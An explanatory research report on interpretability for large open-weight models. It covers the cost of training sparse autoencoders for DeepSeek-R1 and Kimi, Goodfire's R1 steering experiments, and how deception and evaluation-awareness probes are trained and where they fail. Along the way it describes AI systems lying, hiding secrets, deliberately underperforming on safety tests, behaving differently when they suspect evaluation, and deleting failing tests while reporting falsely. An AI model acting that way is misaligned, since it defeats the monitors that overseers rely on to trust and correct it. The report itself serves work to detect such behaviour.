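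The SAE is small by comparison. Training it takes about 15 GB of memory, including the extra numbers stored for each weight, and a good gaming graphics card has that much. An H200 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish the training in about four hours if the disk could supply a gigabyte of activations per second, which is perhaps four times the speed of an ordinary hard drive. Someone who received a copy of R1's stored activations could therefore train an SAE without running R1.

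### Getting activations out of a trillion-parameter model

You can't estimate how long the work takes from the number of operations alone, because a simple program for recording activations leaves the GPUs idle most of the time. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company sped this up for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter reasoning model. Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for three billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as an example of a simple program's speed, this would take about a year.

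Inference servers, the programs companies use to answer many users at once, are far faster, but the methods that make them fast also make activations awkward to record. The servers join texts from different requests into one long batch, cut long texts into pieces, and split the work of each layer across several GPUs. A researcher who saves the numbers as they appear can end up with fragments of activations, or with whole activations but no record of which word each belongs to.

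Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, to record the residual stream just after the MLP added its result, because by then the server has combined the work of the eight GPUs. Sending activations straight to main memory would delay the model, so the modified server first quickly copies them to a reserved area of GPU memory. One background process then moves them to main memory. Another groups them by original text, labels each with its position, compresses them and writes them to disk.

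Goodfire also saved time by preparing the text in advance. A model has to write one token at a time, but it can read many tokens of finished text in parallel. A researcher can therefore have a reasoning model write its answers once, save them, and feed them back in later to record the activations faster.

The modified server processed 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs. At that speed, ten such servers process three billion tokens in six hours, using about 480 GPU-hours, and the activations fill about 33 TB after compression. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost around $1,400. Kimi K2 and R1 use a similar number of parameters per token, so one server would take roughly 20 hours to process a billion tokens with R1 at the same speed. These figures don't include the engineers' time, which probably cost Goodfire much more than the GPUs.

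Goodfire trained an SAE on the stored activations and used it to steer Kimi while it was reasoning, by strengthening and weakening features. The company has published a demonstration but no systematic test.

### What other SAEs have cost

A single consumer GPU is enough for small models. Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B* recorded the activations of one MLP in a nine-billion-parameter model over 50 million tokens, then trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on them. Both steps together took about four hours on an Nvidia RTX 4090.

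Wang and colleagues, a university group that compared SAEs' readability with their usefulness for steering, trained 90 SAEs on two Nvidia A800 GPUs. Training 30 SAEs took 17 hours for Gemma 2 2B, 37 hours for Qwen 2.5 3B and 60 hours for Gemma 2 9B. The total was about 230 GPU-hours, or two and a half per SAE. Each SAE had a dictionary of 16K features, and each training run used about 500 million tokens.

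Covering a whole model takes far more computing. In 2024, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. This took over 20% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million GB) of activations (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024). GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so Gemma Scope took about 800 times the computing estimated for one layer of R1, even though the largest Gemma 2 model has only 27 billion parameters.

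The difference comes from how much the group covered. It trained SAEs at three positions in every layer of two models, and at selected layers of a third. It trained each SAE on four to sixteen billion tokens and released more than 2,000 SAEs, counting versions with different numbers of active features. It also stored activations as 32-bit numbers, which take twice the disk space of 16-bit numbers. The activations for eight billion tokens at a single position in Gemma 2 9B filled about 100 TiB. Storing the residual stream of every layer in R1 for eight billion tokens would take about 7 PB, even with 16-bit numbers.

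Lieberum and colleagues stored activations because they calculated that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs less than a tenth as much as regenerating them once, and because they wanted to be able to retrain SAEs with different settings. Their main difficulty was reading the disks fast enough. Training one SAE for Gemma 2 9B required reading more than a gibibyte per second, so they set up shared servers that read each batch of activations once and passed it to several training programs.

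Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a successor to Gemma Scope that covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained tools with more than a trillion parameters in total, far more than the models themselves have.

Part of the added computing and storage went to tools that span several layers, which can pick up features that a model spreads across them. If every layer in such a tool can write to every later one, its number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* that they kept the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers by skipping inactive features, and that they started from SAEs already trained on single layers. They still trained cross-layer transcoders,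 which cover all of a model's layers together, only for the two smallest models. For the others, they used a tool that covers four layers instead.

Both suites come from DeepMind, which also built the Gemma models. They are a guide to how much computing and storage it takes to cover a model thoroughly, but DeepMind had advantages that outsiders lack, including text drawn from the same distribution as Gemma's training data.

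### Reusing stored activations

Outsiders may need far less storage than these figures suggest. SAE training usually uses new activations at every step, so training for twice as long takes twice the storage. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) examines how many different activations an SAE needs if it can train on the same ones repeatedly.

They trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, with four dictionary sizes and three lengths of training. For each combination they varied the number of stored activations, from a fresh one at every step down to a small set repeated 128 times. Very small sets did badly. With 32K features and 128 million training steps (counting one activation as a step), an SAE that saw a million activations 128 times explained 58.7% of the variance, compared with 66.1% when every activation was new. But the scores soon leveled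 off as the sets grew. For the longest training runs, of 1.28 billion steps, these were the smallest sets that came within half a percentage point of the best score:

| Features in dictionary | Activations stored | Disk space | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 20 million | 0.16 TB | 64-fold |
| 32K | 40 million | 0.33 TB | 32-fold |
| 64K | 80 million | 0.66 TB | 16-fold |
| 128K | 160 million | 1.3 TB | 8-fold |

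Storing a fresh activation for every step would have taken 10.5 TB. The number of activations needed doubles when the dictionary doubles in size. Once training is long enough, extending it has little effect on that number.

Koriagin and colleagues describe the diminishing value of repetition with a formula borrowed from research on training language models. If an SAE sees $U$ different activations once and then repeats them $R$ more times, the training is worth about as much as

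$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

fresh activations, where $R^*$ is a constant that they estimate from the results. When $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, a repeated activation is nearly as good as a new one. When $R$ is much larger, further repetition adds almost nothing. Fitting one value to all four dictionary sizes gave $R^* = 13.7$. By that formula, 160 million activations seen eight times are worth about a billion fresh ones, while 40 million seen 32 times are worth only about 530 million. A version in which $R^*$ falls by about 31% with each doubling of the dictionary fits the data better, which means that large dictionaries tolerate less repetition.

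The leveling-off also appeared at two other layers of Llama, in three Qwen3 models, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Meeting the same standard took 80 million activations from mathematical text, instead of 40 million. Automated interpretation scores stayed high throughout. The exception to the pattern was feature absorption, a flaw in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. It got worse with more varied activations for two of the three dictionary sizes tested.

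If the same rule applied to R1, a dictionary of 65,536 features would need about 80 million activations, which would take up 1.1 TB. R1 would have to process only 80 million tokens, so the total computation for one layer would fall about sevenfold, to $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Running the model and training the dictionary would then take about the same amount of computation.

That is very uncertain, though. The largest models in the study have eight billion parameters, and all the main experiments used 32 active features. Each result comes from a single training run, and the group did not measure how much time the method saves. Goodfire expects larger models to need more data because they represent more concepts, and says that an SAE for a model the size of Kimi K2 needs billions of tokens. Nobody seems to have compared SAEs trained with each amount of data on a very large model.

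A stored set of activations can also miss rare features, which is a concern for anyone investigating misbehavior. Koriagin and colleagues point out that an SAE cannot learn a feature that is missing from the set, however often the data is repeated. If a feature appears independently on a share $p$ of tokens, a set of $U$ activations misses it with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that appears on one token in 100 million, a set of 20 million would miss it 82% of the time, while 1.28 billion fresh activations would almost certainly include it. Explained variance, the score used to choose the set, would hardly change either way, so it can't be used to detect the omission. Even with fresh activations, though, a 16K dictionary would probably not learn a feature that rare. An outsider looking for an uncommon behavior would do better to add text that is likely to provoke it.

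### Goodfire's SAEs for R1

Goodfire released two SAEs for the full R1 in April 2025. According to Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, they were the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model, and for any model of that size. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and Goodfire wanted to see what R1 represents while writing one.

Both SAEs were trained on activations from layer 37. Goodfire trained one on a reasoning dataset it assembled and published, which has about 27,300 entries, and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large public collection of mathematical reasoning. To run R1 at the necessary scale, it used an inference engine it had built for this kind of work. Goodfire hasn't said how many tokens or GPU-hours the training took, so we can only guess how much computing it required from estimates like those above.

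The configuration file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* shows that the math SAE has 28,672 features, four for every number in an activation, with 128 active on each token. That is a small dictionary for such a large model, less than a quarter the size of the larger *Llama Scope* dictionaries. Goodfire's SAEs may well combine concepts in one feature that a larger dictionary would separate, and they may leave out rarer concepts.

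Few independent researchers can run R1, so Goodfire also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Anyone with a laptop can use these to look up what a feature seems to respond to. Checking whether the feature is active on a new prompt still requires a server that can hold R1, or activations from someone who has such a server.

One of the two SAEs was also wrong at first, and Goodfire replaced the file on April 17. An incorrect SAE still lists active features for any input, and the mistake may not be obvious from that list. Anyone reusing a published SAE should first check how well it rebuilds the model's activations.

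Many of the features correspond to typical behaviors of reasoning models. Goodfire singles out backtracking, in which the model abandons one line of thought and tries another. An ordinary chat model does this much less, so an SAE for Llama might have no feature for it. Finding the feature in R1 doesn't show why R1 backtracks, or whether it does so at the right time.

### Steering a model that reasons

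Most of Goodfire's early experiments with these SAEs were attempts at steering. In one, it asked R1 to multiply 1,024 by 2 while strengthening a feature for division. In another, it asked for the meaning of life while strengthening a feature for answering quickly, which shortened the model's thinking. Both worked at some strengths, but R1 differed in two ways from the models Goodfire had steered before.

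Goodfire normally starts steering at the first token of a model's response, but this had no useful effect with R1. Steering worked only after R1 had written an opening like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,". Goodfire suggests that such openings were so common in R1's training that the model treats them almost as part of the user's prompt.

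The activations provide some evidence for this. Language models tend to have attention sinks, tokens with unusually large activations, at the start of their responses. R1 had them toward the end of its stock opening. Goodfire also found that feature activity differed strongly between the prompt (with the opening included), the chain of thought and the final answer. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it. A more direct test would be to remove or replace the opening and see whether steering then begins to work at a different point.

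The attention sinks also matter for training an SAE on R1. Leaving out the first token of each text works against massive activations in Llama 3.1, but it would not exclude any that occur several words into R1's response, so researchers should check for them there.

In an ordinary model, strengthening a feature for dogs makes the text more and more about dogs until it stops making sense. But with some features in R1, Goodfire saw the intended change appear and then disappear as it raised the strength. R1 went back to its original behavior, and became incoherent only at still higher strengths.

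Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 somehow detects when its activations are in a confused state and corrects for it. Training might encourage this, since a reasoning model often has to detect that an approach isn't working. If other reasoning models do the same, suppressing a behavior such as dishonesty could be harder than it looks, because a model might compensate for the change.

That would be important if true, but the evidence is weak. There are more mundane explanations. For example, later layers may be unable to use an activation so far outside its normal range, and may rely instead on information from other tokens. Goodfire could test this by adding random vectors of the same size and checking whether they trigger the correction. It could also look for features that become active just before R1 reverts, and check whether the steered behavior persists when they are suppressed.

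Goodfire acknowledged that this work was preliminary and said it had not systematically investigated how often the two effects occur or what causes them. The announcement shows selected examples without success rates and gives no scores for how well the SAEs rebuild R1's activations. Both SAEs cover a single layer, so they can't follow a computation from one layer to the next. Neither published steering example involves misbehavior, and Goodfire mentions dishonesty only as something future work might try to suppress.

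### The smaller "R1" models

Several other SAEs have R1 in their names but belong to different models. DeepSeek also released distilled versions of R1, which are Llama and Qwen models that it trained further on text written by R1. They are small enough to run on one GPU. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, has a set of SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter version, listed as *Llama Scope R1* and made by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Its entry for one of these SAEs, at layer 23, suggests that the team used 400 million tokens of ordinary text and 400 million of mathematical reasoning.

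A group called qresearch trained an SAE on layer 19 of the same model using chat conversations, with computing donated by the cloud company Runpod. EleutherAI has published SAEs and transcoders for the distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters.

Tools built for the distilled models let researchers practice, with little computing, on a model that reasons at length, and they might suggest what to look for in R1. They don't work on R1's activations, which have a different length and come from a different network. A distilled model was trained to imitate R1's text, so it may represent the same habit differently or lack a problem that R1 has.

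### Which of today's strongest open models have SAEs?

R1 is nearly two years old, and the strongest open-weight models are now much larger and better. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on his software blog, noted that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56 TB download. The server that holds R1 has eight H200s with about 1.13 TB of memory in total, which is too little for K3. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came close to the best closed models. Willison reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

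No public SAE seems to exist for either of these Kimi models, and Goodfire's SAE for the older Kimi K2 Thinking does not appear to be public. In September 2026, Goodfire's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered SAEs for R1, two Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but none for Kimi. DeepSeek-V4 also seems to have no public SAE. It is a little over half the size of K3, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

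| Model | Public SAEs | Who made them |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | None known | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | None known | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 | None known | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two, at layer 37 | Goodfire |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | None known | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Every layer | Alibaba, the developer |
| Qwen3.8-27B | All 64 layers, trained on code | An independent developer |

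Qwen has the best coverage, but only for its smaller models. The largest in *Qwen-Scope* are a 27-billion-parameter model and a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses three billion parameters at a time. People can browse the 27-billion-parameter model's features on Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* page without downloading anything. *Qwen-Scope* does not include the large open model of the same generation, which SemiAnalysis lists at 397 billion parameters. Alibaba trained both the models and the SAEs, so this coverage depended on the developer choosing to provide it.

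The suite for the newer Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, was built by an outside developer. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has 40,960 features for each of the model's 64 layers. The developer used 110 million tokens of programming text per SAE, a small fraction of what DeepMind used for Gemma. The suite was meant to speed up the model's writing by helping a small draft model guess its next words. A safety researcher could still use it to study how the model cheats on programming tasks, though it may be poor at anything unrelated to code.

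Public SAEs therefore lag well behind the strongest open models, and cost is only part of the reason. By Goodfire's figures for Kimi K2, recording one layer's activations in a trillion-parameter model takes a few hundred GPU-hours, which many companies and some universities could pay for. The models also change quickly. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro 100 days after those of K3, with a different attention mechanism in 24 of the 93 layers. An SAE trained on K3 might still work on K3.1 Pro, as the SAEs for base Llama did on its chat version, but someone would have to check. An outsider who wants to study the newest Kimi or DeepSeek model has to train an SAE for it or choose a tool that doesn't need one.

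## How are probes trained without the developer's labeled examples?

An outsider can build a probe for a model as new as Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as they can run it, because a probe doesn't need a dictionary of features. It does need labeled texts, some that show a property such as lying and some that don't. Outsiders have to produce these themselves, and how they do so largely determines what the probe detects.

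### Fitting a direction

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used a typical method to build deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B on a single GPU. They took 306 true facts and cut the last five words from each, leaving unfinished sentences, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", that could still end truthfully or falsely. They ran each one through the model twice, once after a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) calling the assistant honest and once after one calling it deceptive. They recorded activations only for the unfinished sentence, because the system prompt contains the label.

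Averaging over the tokens gives one activation $x$ per example. The simplest probe subtracts the average honest activation $\mu^-$ from the average deceptive one $\mu^+$:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad s(x) = w \cdot x.$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of $(4, 4)$ for deceptive examples and $(2, 5)$ for honest ones. The direction would be the difference between the averages, $(2, -1)$. The deceptive average would score 4 and the honest average −1. A new activation of $(3.5, 4)$ would score 3, which is closer to the deceptive average's score.

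Logistic regression searches for the weights $w$ and bias $b$ that best predict the labels. It turns each score into a probability,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}},$$

and training minimizes

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p(x_i) + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p(x_i))\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a deceptive example and 0 for an honest one. The last term keeps the weights small. Unlike the difference of means, logistic regression takes account of how the entries of an activation vary together, so it can discount an entry that swings widely for unrelated reasons. Bajwa and Poesio found it better for detecting deception, while the difference of means was better for steering. For sycophancy it was the other way round.

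Fitting a probe takes very little computing. Activations in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 numbers, so a probe for one layer has 8,193 parameters (8,192 weights and a bias), compared with 940 million for the SAE in the estimate for R1. Averaged activations for 612 examples take up about 10 MB, and a laptop can fit the probe in seconds. Nearly all the computing goes into running the model to get the activations.

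Bajwa and Poesio had only about 490 training examples, while each Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 numbers. Many different directions therefore separate the deceptive examples from the honest ones perfectly, and only some of them have much to do with deception. A probe can score well on familiar text by using features that merely accompany deception in the training data, so researchers test probes on new kinds of text, and Bajwa and Poesio base their conclusions on those scores. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for a probe that does no better than chance.

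A probe also needs a cutoff to raise alerts. A common method is to run the probe on ordinary requests and set the cutoff so that the probe flags 1% of the responses.

### Where the labels come from

Each source of labels can teach a probe something that nobody intended.

| Source of labels | Examples | What the probe may detect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting instructions | The same fact after "be honest" and "be deceptive" | Pretending, or the words of the instruction |
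| Role-play | A character with a reason to lie | Fiction, or the character's way of speaking |
| Another model's grades | Transcripts that a judge model marked as lies | The judge's mistakes |
| Origin of the text | Benchmark questions and real chats | Topic and formatting |
| The model's own answers | Replies to "did you lie?" | Readiness to confess |
| Fine-tuning | A copy of the model trained to lie | Traces of the training, or a reflex with no belief behind it |

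With contrasting instructions, the system prompt can still affect the probe even when it is left out of the recording, because attention heads can carry information about the word "deceptive" forward into the fact. The probe's performance also depends heavily on the exact wording of the instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer for only 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

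A subtler flaw of role-play is that the false statements it produces may not be lies. Most researchers define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, and a model playing a flat-earther may temporarily represent the earth as flat.

Automatic labels can be wrong. *Liars' Bench*, a public collection of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, includes a dataset that counts a model's incorrect answer to a hazardous question under pressure as a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used another model to check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's responses. Its judgments differed from the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers, so some of the "lies" may be correct answers.

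A probe trained on examples labeled by their origin can learn a shortcut instead of the intended concept. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a probe for harmful requests in 2025, they noticed that their harmful examples were all instructions and only the harmless ones contained questions. A probe could have done well by detecting question marks.

Asking the model about its own traits isn't a reliable alternative, at least with Llama 3.3 70B. When Cooney and colleagues asked it about four hidden traits that it didn't have, such as inventing citations, it falsely answered that it had them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. The rate for two newer Qwen models was at most 2.5%.

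### Deception probes since 2025

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published the best-known deception probes in February 2025. It trained them on Llama 3.3 70B using contrasting instructions and short facts about subjects such as planets and whales, a method that Bajwa and Poesio later reused. It tested them on very different text, including scenarios in which the model hides insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 for these tests.

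However, one headline result was too high. Apollo reported that a probe caught 96% of the lies in role-play scenarios at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's code, which set the cutoff using the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average score. With the cutoff corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

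Cooney and colleagues also trained Apollo-style probes for 31 open-weight models of up to a trillion parameters. They gave each model 64 prompts telling it to lie about trivia it could answer correctly and 64 telling it to be honest. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Chance is 0.5. The follow-up probe uses the activation where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie?". The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the transcript without the system prompt.

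| Model | Apollo-style probe | Follow-up probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The probe detects lies far better than the judge on Llama 3.3 70B, because that model doesn't write out its reasoning and the judge has little evidence. The judge does better on reasoning models, which tend to reveal the lie in their chain of thought. However, nobody had told these models to hide anything from a reader of their reasoning.

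The probes did much worse on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models to hold a secret and deny it. One version assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine endings when it translates her sentences into French, but says it doesn't know her gender. Median balanced accuracy for the Apollo-style probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still usually scored a lie above an honest answer, but the cutoff chosen on ordinary requests separated the two barely better than chance. The judge scored 0.82, partly because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

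To test whether fine-tuning had lowered the probes' scores, the group gave the original Qwen3.5-27B the secret about the user's gender in a system prompt. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 in this test, so fine-tuning probably explains why its median fell from 0.81 to 0.65 on the trained models. But the Apollo-style probe scored only 0.5 even without fine-tuning, possibly because pretending not to know something is a different kind of lie from stating a falsehood.

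*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of lie in *Liars' Bench*, where models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. The benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which reads layer 20, has an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, so it usually ranks the honest answer as more deceptive. A similar probe at the middle layer usually ranked the lies as more deceptive, but flagged none of them at the benchmark's cutoff. Wording is a large part of the problem. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, so a detector that only recognizes the phrase "I do not know" gets an AUROC of 0.916.

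To remove that cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence. Their main directions from role-play did no better than random ones at Llama's middle layer. They then tried a method that needs no lies to produce labels. They had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the tested model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could. They put the same denials after every question and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This difference separated true denials from false ones on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. With cutoffs that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

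When a probe fails on new kinds of data, the activations often still contain the information it needs, but the probe has learned the wrong direction. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other kinds of deception, where it scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. Yoo and Skapars narrowed the gap without using any target labels. They split the training activations into 100 main directions of variation, had a language model describe each one from example texts, and kept the 19 that seemed most likely to apply elsewhere. This raised the 0.706 score to 0.881, but the 0.606 score, for deliberate underperformance, rose only to 0.662.

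Natarajan and colleagues think the search for one general deception probe is misguided. Across ten datasets, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.689 with the default instructions and 0.721 with the best single alternative. Picking the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but those picks were made after seeing the results. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came from using instructions about lying under pressure on questions from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict what they know when pressured.

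Some results are more encouraging. In *Rift* (2026), a probe built on a small Qwen model also detected deception in two other small model families and in several languages, even after the researchers padded the honest prompts to the length of the deceptive ones. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) probed Llama and Qwen models for deceptive arguments and reported over 90% accuracy for larger versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason. It also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encode deception, depending on the model. If that is right, it would help explain why probes trained on different examples find different directions.

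### Probes for evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and have tried to detect it with probes because the model's output may not mention it.

These probes need very little data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a test and once as real use, and took the difference between the average activations for the two versions. The probes worked in five of six models, but in the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they were near chance in most layers. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers, and compared them with simple rules based on prompt length and special tokens.

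Several of these studies take their test labels from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which records whether a text belongs to testing or to deployment, not whether the model noticed. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which covers 11 models, includes the caveat that these labels don't capture all of evaluation awareness.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) got labels for individual prompts by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and to not mention evaluation in its reasoning. The sign does respond to the idea of evaluation, since it appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset when a system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation.

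The group then fitted ten probes to the original model and used them to predict the sign before it appeared. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. It reached 0.794 on real chats, but was close to chance on two sets of prompts designed to study evaluation awareness. The four probes based on contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of them scored 0.931 on a set of reasoning puzzles, but the first word of those prompts predicted the sign better, with an AUROC of 0.973.

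The same probe was good for steering the behavior, even though it was a poor detector of it. Adding its direction raised the sign's frequency on a set of harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.2%.

The experiment may be a somewhat unfair test of the probes, because fine-tuning could have changed the representations they read. The sign also follows exam-like formatting more than suspicion about a request's purpose. But obvious cues should make recognition easier to detect, and most of the probes still failed.

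### Few alerts are real when the behavior is rare

Suppose a company searches a million transcripts from an open model, and 100 of them contain serious deception. Its probe flags 90% of the bad transcripts and 1% of the others. That makes 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The probe is quite useful for finding bad transcripts. A reader would go through about 112 alerts to find one, instead of 10,000 transcripts chosen at random, and a judge model could check the alerts first. Blocking every flagged conversation would be absurd, because almost all of the alerts are false alarms.

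A stricter cutoff with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts, but it would miss more bad transcripts. Measuring such a low rate also takes a lot of work, since it takes around 100,000 harmless transcripts to see ten false alarms. A 90% detection rate is optimistic, given the results above.

### Do SAE features make better probes?

Another way to build a probe is to pick the few SAE features that differ most between the two groups and fit logistic regression to those alone. Many researchers expected such probes to generalize better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental cues.

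Smith and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 requests, some harmful and some not. They then tested on other datasets and on new jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new text. Probes using a single SAE feature were much worse. Probes using about 20 features matched the linear probe on familiar text but did worse on the new text, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

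*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with standard probes on 113 classification tasks. It tested whether a researcher who picks the best of five standard methods on validation data would get better results by adding SAE probes to the options. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was picked for 14 of the tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either. In separate comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when examples were mislabeled, and often did worse on altered text, such as translations.

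Goodfire objects that such evaluations mostly use clean labels and involve little change between training and use. This fairly describes many of the 113 tasks, but both groups also tested new kinds of text.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, raised a better objection in an exchange with the DeepMind team. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, probes that use a few of its features might not generalize much better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small set of concepts, which isn't really a question about SAEs. Smith and colleagues themselves mention that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

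*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs should be used to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. A researcher can search an SAE's features for anything associated with an outcome, such as which headlines people click on. The DeepMind team noticed its question-mark problem by looking at SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets without an SAE, by reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest, so the advantage of SAEs here may be convenience.

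The list of concepts may also be very incomplete. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, though they explained about 71% of the variance.

The two tools work well together, and Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE can come from a different model than the one being probed. A dataset's flaws don't depend on the model, so someone who wants to probe Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has no public SAE, could first check their examples with the SAEs for a small Gemma model.

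### Behaviors that nobody has labeled

A probe scores every text, including texts that show a behavior nobody had in mind when choosing the examples, so it sometimes helps people find such behavior by accident. For example, a deception probe may give a high score to a transcript in which a coding model makes a false report about its tests. Someone reading the highest-scoring transcripts could then discover that the model had deleted the failing tests. If the model deletes the tests and openly says so, there is no deception for the probe to detect.

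A low score is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong. An outsider can't estimate how often the probe would miss an unlabeled behavior, because measuring a detection rate requires labeled cases. Once the outsider finds a first case by reading transcripts or browsing SAE features, a few dozen contrasting examples may be enough to fit a new probe. That probe still needs testing on other kinds of text.

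## Which tools avoid training a dictionary of features?

Kimi K3 has no public SAE, and an outsider who wants to study it may also lack labeled examples for a probe. Without either, they can still examine the model's own neurons, calculate which words an activation makes more likely, or have another language model describe the activation in English. The describing model needs a lot of training, but it produces sentences instead of numbered features that somebody still has to interpret.

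### Reading neurons directly

Researchers turned from neurons to learned features because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

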